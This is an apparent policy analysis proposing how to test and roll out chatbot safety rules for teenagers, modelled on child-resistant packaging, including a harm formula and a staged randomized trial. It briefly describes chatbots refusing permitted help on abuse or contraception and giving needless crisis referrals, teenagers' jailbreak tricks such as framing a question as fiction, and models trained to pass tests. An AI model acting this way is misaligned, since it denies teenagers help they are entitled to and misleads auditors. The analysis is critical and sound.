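Some teenagers ask a chatbot about their sexuality, their health or trouble at home because they can't safely ask anyone nearby. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would let a parent with a family account read every conversation. Ambrose warns that this could endanger children whose parents don't have their interests at heart, and EFF adds that the stored records would attract hackers and people involved in custody disputes or lawsuits.

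No study has measured how many teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot if a parent could read their conversations. The risk comes from the transcripts, and a law can set strict defaults without giving parents access to them. The SAFE KIDS Act requires companies to tell parents only which chatbots a child used and for how long. It also allows an exception to crisis alerts when there is a reasonable basis to believe that telling the parent is not in the child's best interest, and the child is warned in advance that alerts are possible. A teenager in a violent home could then use a chatbot with the protective settings on and still keep the conversation private.

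Restrictions on content can also deprive teenagers of help. A chatbot that refuses to discuss abuse or contraception would pass any test that counted only dangerous answers. A good test must therefore also penalise such refusals, just as the government fails a child-resistant medicine cap that adults can't open.

### A packaging test for chatbots

The rules for medicine caps set a maximum share of children who may open the package and a minimum share of adults who must be able to open it. A chatbot rule could use the same structure. The pass marks below are illustrative, because nobody has the data to set them properly.

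| Medicine caps | Chatbot equivalent | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Children try to open the package | Testers hold long conversations in the role of a teenager | An unsafe reply in fewer than 1% of conversations |
| Older adults open and close it | Parents find, change and restore a setting | 90% succeed within ten minutes |
| None; every buyer gets the same cap | The age check sorts adults from minors | At most 2% of adults restricted, and at least 80% of minors with a false adult age found |
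| Testing of a fixed design | Testing again when the model changes | A pass before every release |
| National counts of poisonings and deaths | Published data on who is protected and what happens to them | Every six months |

#### Unsafe replies

Tests should measure failures per conversation, because small failure rates per reply add up. If a chatbot gives one unsafe reply in 1,000 and each reply is independent, a 200-reply conversation has an 18% chance of containing at least one. The chance would be higher if replies became less safe as the conversation went on.

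Clinicians would write the scripts and decide beforehand what counts as unsafe, as psychiatrists did for the Youth AI Safety Institute's crisis prompts. Limits should be stricter for more harmful failures, just as the packaging test is stricter for blister packs of more harmful tablets. Regulators might accept excessive flattery in a few per cent of conversations but require that fewer than one in 1,000 give instructions on suicide.

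Low limits on failure rates take a lot of testing to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 conversations with no failures. For a rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 conversations with no failures. Software that simulates a teenager could produce that many in a day, with clinicians checking a sample. Two reviewers should judge each sampled conversation separately and report how often they agree.

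Halfway through the packaging test, the tester shows the children how the package opens and lets them try again. A chatbot test could have a similar second round, repeating the conversations with tricks that teenagers already share online, such as claiming that a question is for a story. Testers could also ask a separate set of harmless but sensitive questions, about periods or a parent's drinking, to identify chatbots that pass by refusing to talk. These questions would also reveal needless crisis referrals, which ChatGPT often gave in the institute's tests.

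#### Parents

The SAFE KIDS Act and California's SB 1119 both make companies test their controls on parents and children, but neither sets a pass mark. A rule could set one using a panel of 100 parents, which should include some who have never used a chatbot and some who read English poorly. They would get only what an ordinary customer sees. Each would try to link an account, extend the child's time limit for an exam week, and then restore the original limit.

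The test should include restoring the limit, for the same reason that the adult test for child-resistant caps includes closing the package. Companies that make settings easy to loosen and hard to tighten will weaken them over time, much as banks weakened the overdraft default. Testers should also ask each parent what the setting does. A parent who passes the practical test but believes an alert will arrive within minutes, when it may take hours, may still supervise less than is safe.

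#### Adults wrongly restricted

A rule that limits how often adults are mistaken for minors must also set a minimum share of minors to identify. Otherwise a company could meet the limit by treating everyone as an adult, just as it could meet the minimum by treating everyone as a minor. Both rates are hard to measure. A company could offer a random sample of account holders a free month for proving their age, but minors who had lied about theirs would decline. Auditors would have to find those minors through a household survey that asked them, with a parent's consent, which accounts they use.

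The rule should also limit how long a mistake lasts. An adult wrongly treated as a minor loses little if they can correct the mistake in five minutes without sending a passport.

#### Retesting and publication

The SAFE KIDS Act requires a new risk assessment before any materially different version is released and an independent audit every year. Companies replace their models so often that an annual audit could describe a product that no longer exists. A workable compromise would be a short automated test before each release and a full test once a year. Unannounced checks in between, with scripts the company has never seen, would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

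The bill's rules on auditors need to change because, read literally, they would prevent anyone from being paid to do an audit. The company pays for its audit, but the auditor may not receive money from any chatbot provider during the audit or have received any in the previous three years. The aim of keeping auditors independent is still sound, and a regulator could achieve it by collecting a fee from companies and choosing the auditors itself.

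Publication is weaker still. The FTC would post a high-level summary of each audit, and approved researchers could see anonymised data, including data on how well different settings work. But they would have to agree not to identify any company, so a researcher who found that one chatbot failed far more often than the rest could not tell parents which. A better rule would make each company publish, under its own name:

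- the share of its under-18 users in the protected version, estimated with an outside survey;
- the share whose settings a parent has loosened, with a separate figure for the heaviest users;
- how many crisis alerts it sent, how quickly they arrived, and how many it should have sent but didn't;
- its failure rates on the standard test, for every model released.

The separate figure for heavy users would show whether the teenagers most at risk are leaving the default, as frequent overdrafters did.

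### What does not carry over from packaging

A chatbot's safeguards are harder to check than a medicine cap, which stays the same after it leaves the factory and is visibly on or off. A chatbot can change overnight, and a parent who looks at the screen may not be able to tell whether the teen version is running. Companies could partly fix this by always showing a label on the screen that parents learn to look for.

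A three-year-old trying to open a child-resistant bottle soon loses interest, but a teenager can rephrase a question to a chatbot, ask friends what worked, or plead with it. A trick that works for one user works for everybody until the company blocks it. Because users keep learning, passing a one-week test can't guarantee that a safeguard will keep working.

Testers of child-resistant packaging can safely give toddlers a package with nothing harmful inside, but it would be wrong to test a chatbot's responses on a suicidal 15-year-old. Adults and software have to play the teenager instead, and they may miss how teenagers talk. The results therefore need checking against real conversations, which the company holds.

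Clinicians may also disagree about whether a reply encouraged dependence, whereas anyone can see that a package is open.

A chatbot's defaults are easier to correct than medicine bottle caps, because a company can fix a bad default on every account the same day, while old bottles stay in people's homes after a rule changes.

### What the formula implies

In the earlier notation, the net fall in harm is R = c × k × e − b. Every number in this table is illustrative.

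| Case | Reached (c) | Kept (k) | Effect (e) | Added harm (b) | Net fall in harm (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional controls | 5% | 100% | 60% | 0 | 3% |
| Default | 85% | 90% | 40% | 0 | 30.6% |
| Default, with less care by parents and some displacement | 85% | 90% | 40% | 5 points | 25.6% |
| The same, but most at-risk teenagers leave | 85% | 40% | 40% | 5 points | 8.6% |
| Default that barely works | 85% | 90% | 5% | 5 points | −1.2% |

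In this example, the optional controls prevent 60% of the harm when a family uses them, while the default prevents only 40% when it is on. The optional controls still prevent less harm overall because so few families use them. To match the 25.6% of harm the default prevents overall, their take-up would have to reach about 43%, several times what Instagram achieved.

The last row shows why a default should be tested before anyone relies on it. With an effect of 5%, the default prevents 3.8% of the harm but adds 5%, leaving children about 1.2% worse off than with no protection. If the other terms keep these values, the effect must exceed 6.5% for the default to do any net good, and about 10.5% for it to beat the optional controls. A working content filter should meet these thresholds easily, but a break reminder that parents mistake for a time limit may not.

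Some of these inputs are close to real figures. Take-up on Snapchat and Instagram falls on either side of 5%, and Meta reports that 90% of teenagers stay in its content setting. The answer depends mostly on e and b, and their values are assumed. No company or government has published a measurement of either for a chatbot.

### A staged rollout

A government could measure a rule's effects by starting it in some places before others, which the United States did not do when it required child-resistant caps on medicine. The CHATBOT Act would repeat that mistake. It would take effect nationwide a year after enactment, and the Government Accountability Office would have two more years to judge how well it works. By then, the office would have no American teenagers outside the rule to compare with those under it.

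Congress could instead have the FTC randomly assign about 100 areas, such as groups of neighbouring counties, to get the new defaults either immediately or six months later, with half in each group. Assigning by area works better than assigning by account because teenagers in the same school share apps and workarounds.

The delay should apply only to settings whose value is in real doubt, such as time limits, memory and notifications. Bans on sexual conversations and the duty to refer suicidal users to help would start everywhere on the first day. An independent board would review early results and end the delay if they showed clear benefit or harm.

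The same experiment can also test education. In half the areas of each group, schools would teach a lesson on flattery, secrecy and when to involve an adult. Some teenagers would then get only the defaults, some only the lesson, some both and some neither. This would be the first direct comparison of the two approaches for chatbots.

Researchers would survey teenagers before the start and after six months. They would ask about experiences with any chatbot, because questions about one product would miss teenagers who had switched to another. They might ask whether a chatbot had talked romantically with them, encouraged them to hurt themselves or told them to hide something from their parents. Hospital records of self-harm could help check the results, but such cases are too rare to be the study's main measure.

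Suppose 10% of teenagers without the new defaults report a serious experience of this kind, and 8% of those with them do. To detect that difference reliably, a survey would need about 3,200 teenagers in each group if each teenager could be assigned at random. If whole areas were assigned instead, the number would rise to perhaps 8,300 in each group, or about 160 in each area, because teenagers in the same area resemble one another. That is a large survey, but a reasonable one for a rule that affects millions of children. Testing whether defaults and lessons work better together than apart would take roughly four times as many teenagers.

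A fall from 10% to 8% means R is 20%. This figure already includes any loss of care by parents and any move to worse products. To improve the rule, officials would also want the separate terms. They can estimate c by including a survey question about which accounts teenagers actually use, and they can get k from company records. If c is 80%, k is 85% and R is 20%, then e is between 29% (if b is zero) and 37% (if b is five points). Asking how often parents discuss chatbots and which products teenagers have moved to would narrow this range.

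California will not assign its defaults at random. They take effect statewide on 1 July 2027, and companies might apply them nationwide because that is simpler. Researchers could still compare Californian teenagers with those in other states before and after that date, but only if someone surveys both groups before the defaults take effect.

Officials should decide how they will respond to different results before the results arrive. If most teenagers keep a time limit on and harm doesn't fall, officials should remove the limit. If harm falls among light users but the heaviest users turn the limit off, the rule should make it harder to turn off or give those teenagers a better reason to keep it on. If parents in the areas where the rule takes effect first have stopped asking about chatbots, companies should have to tell them plainly what the defaults don't cover.
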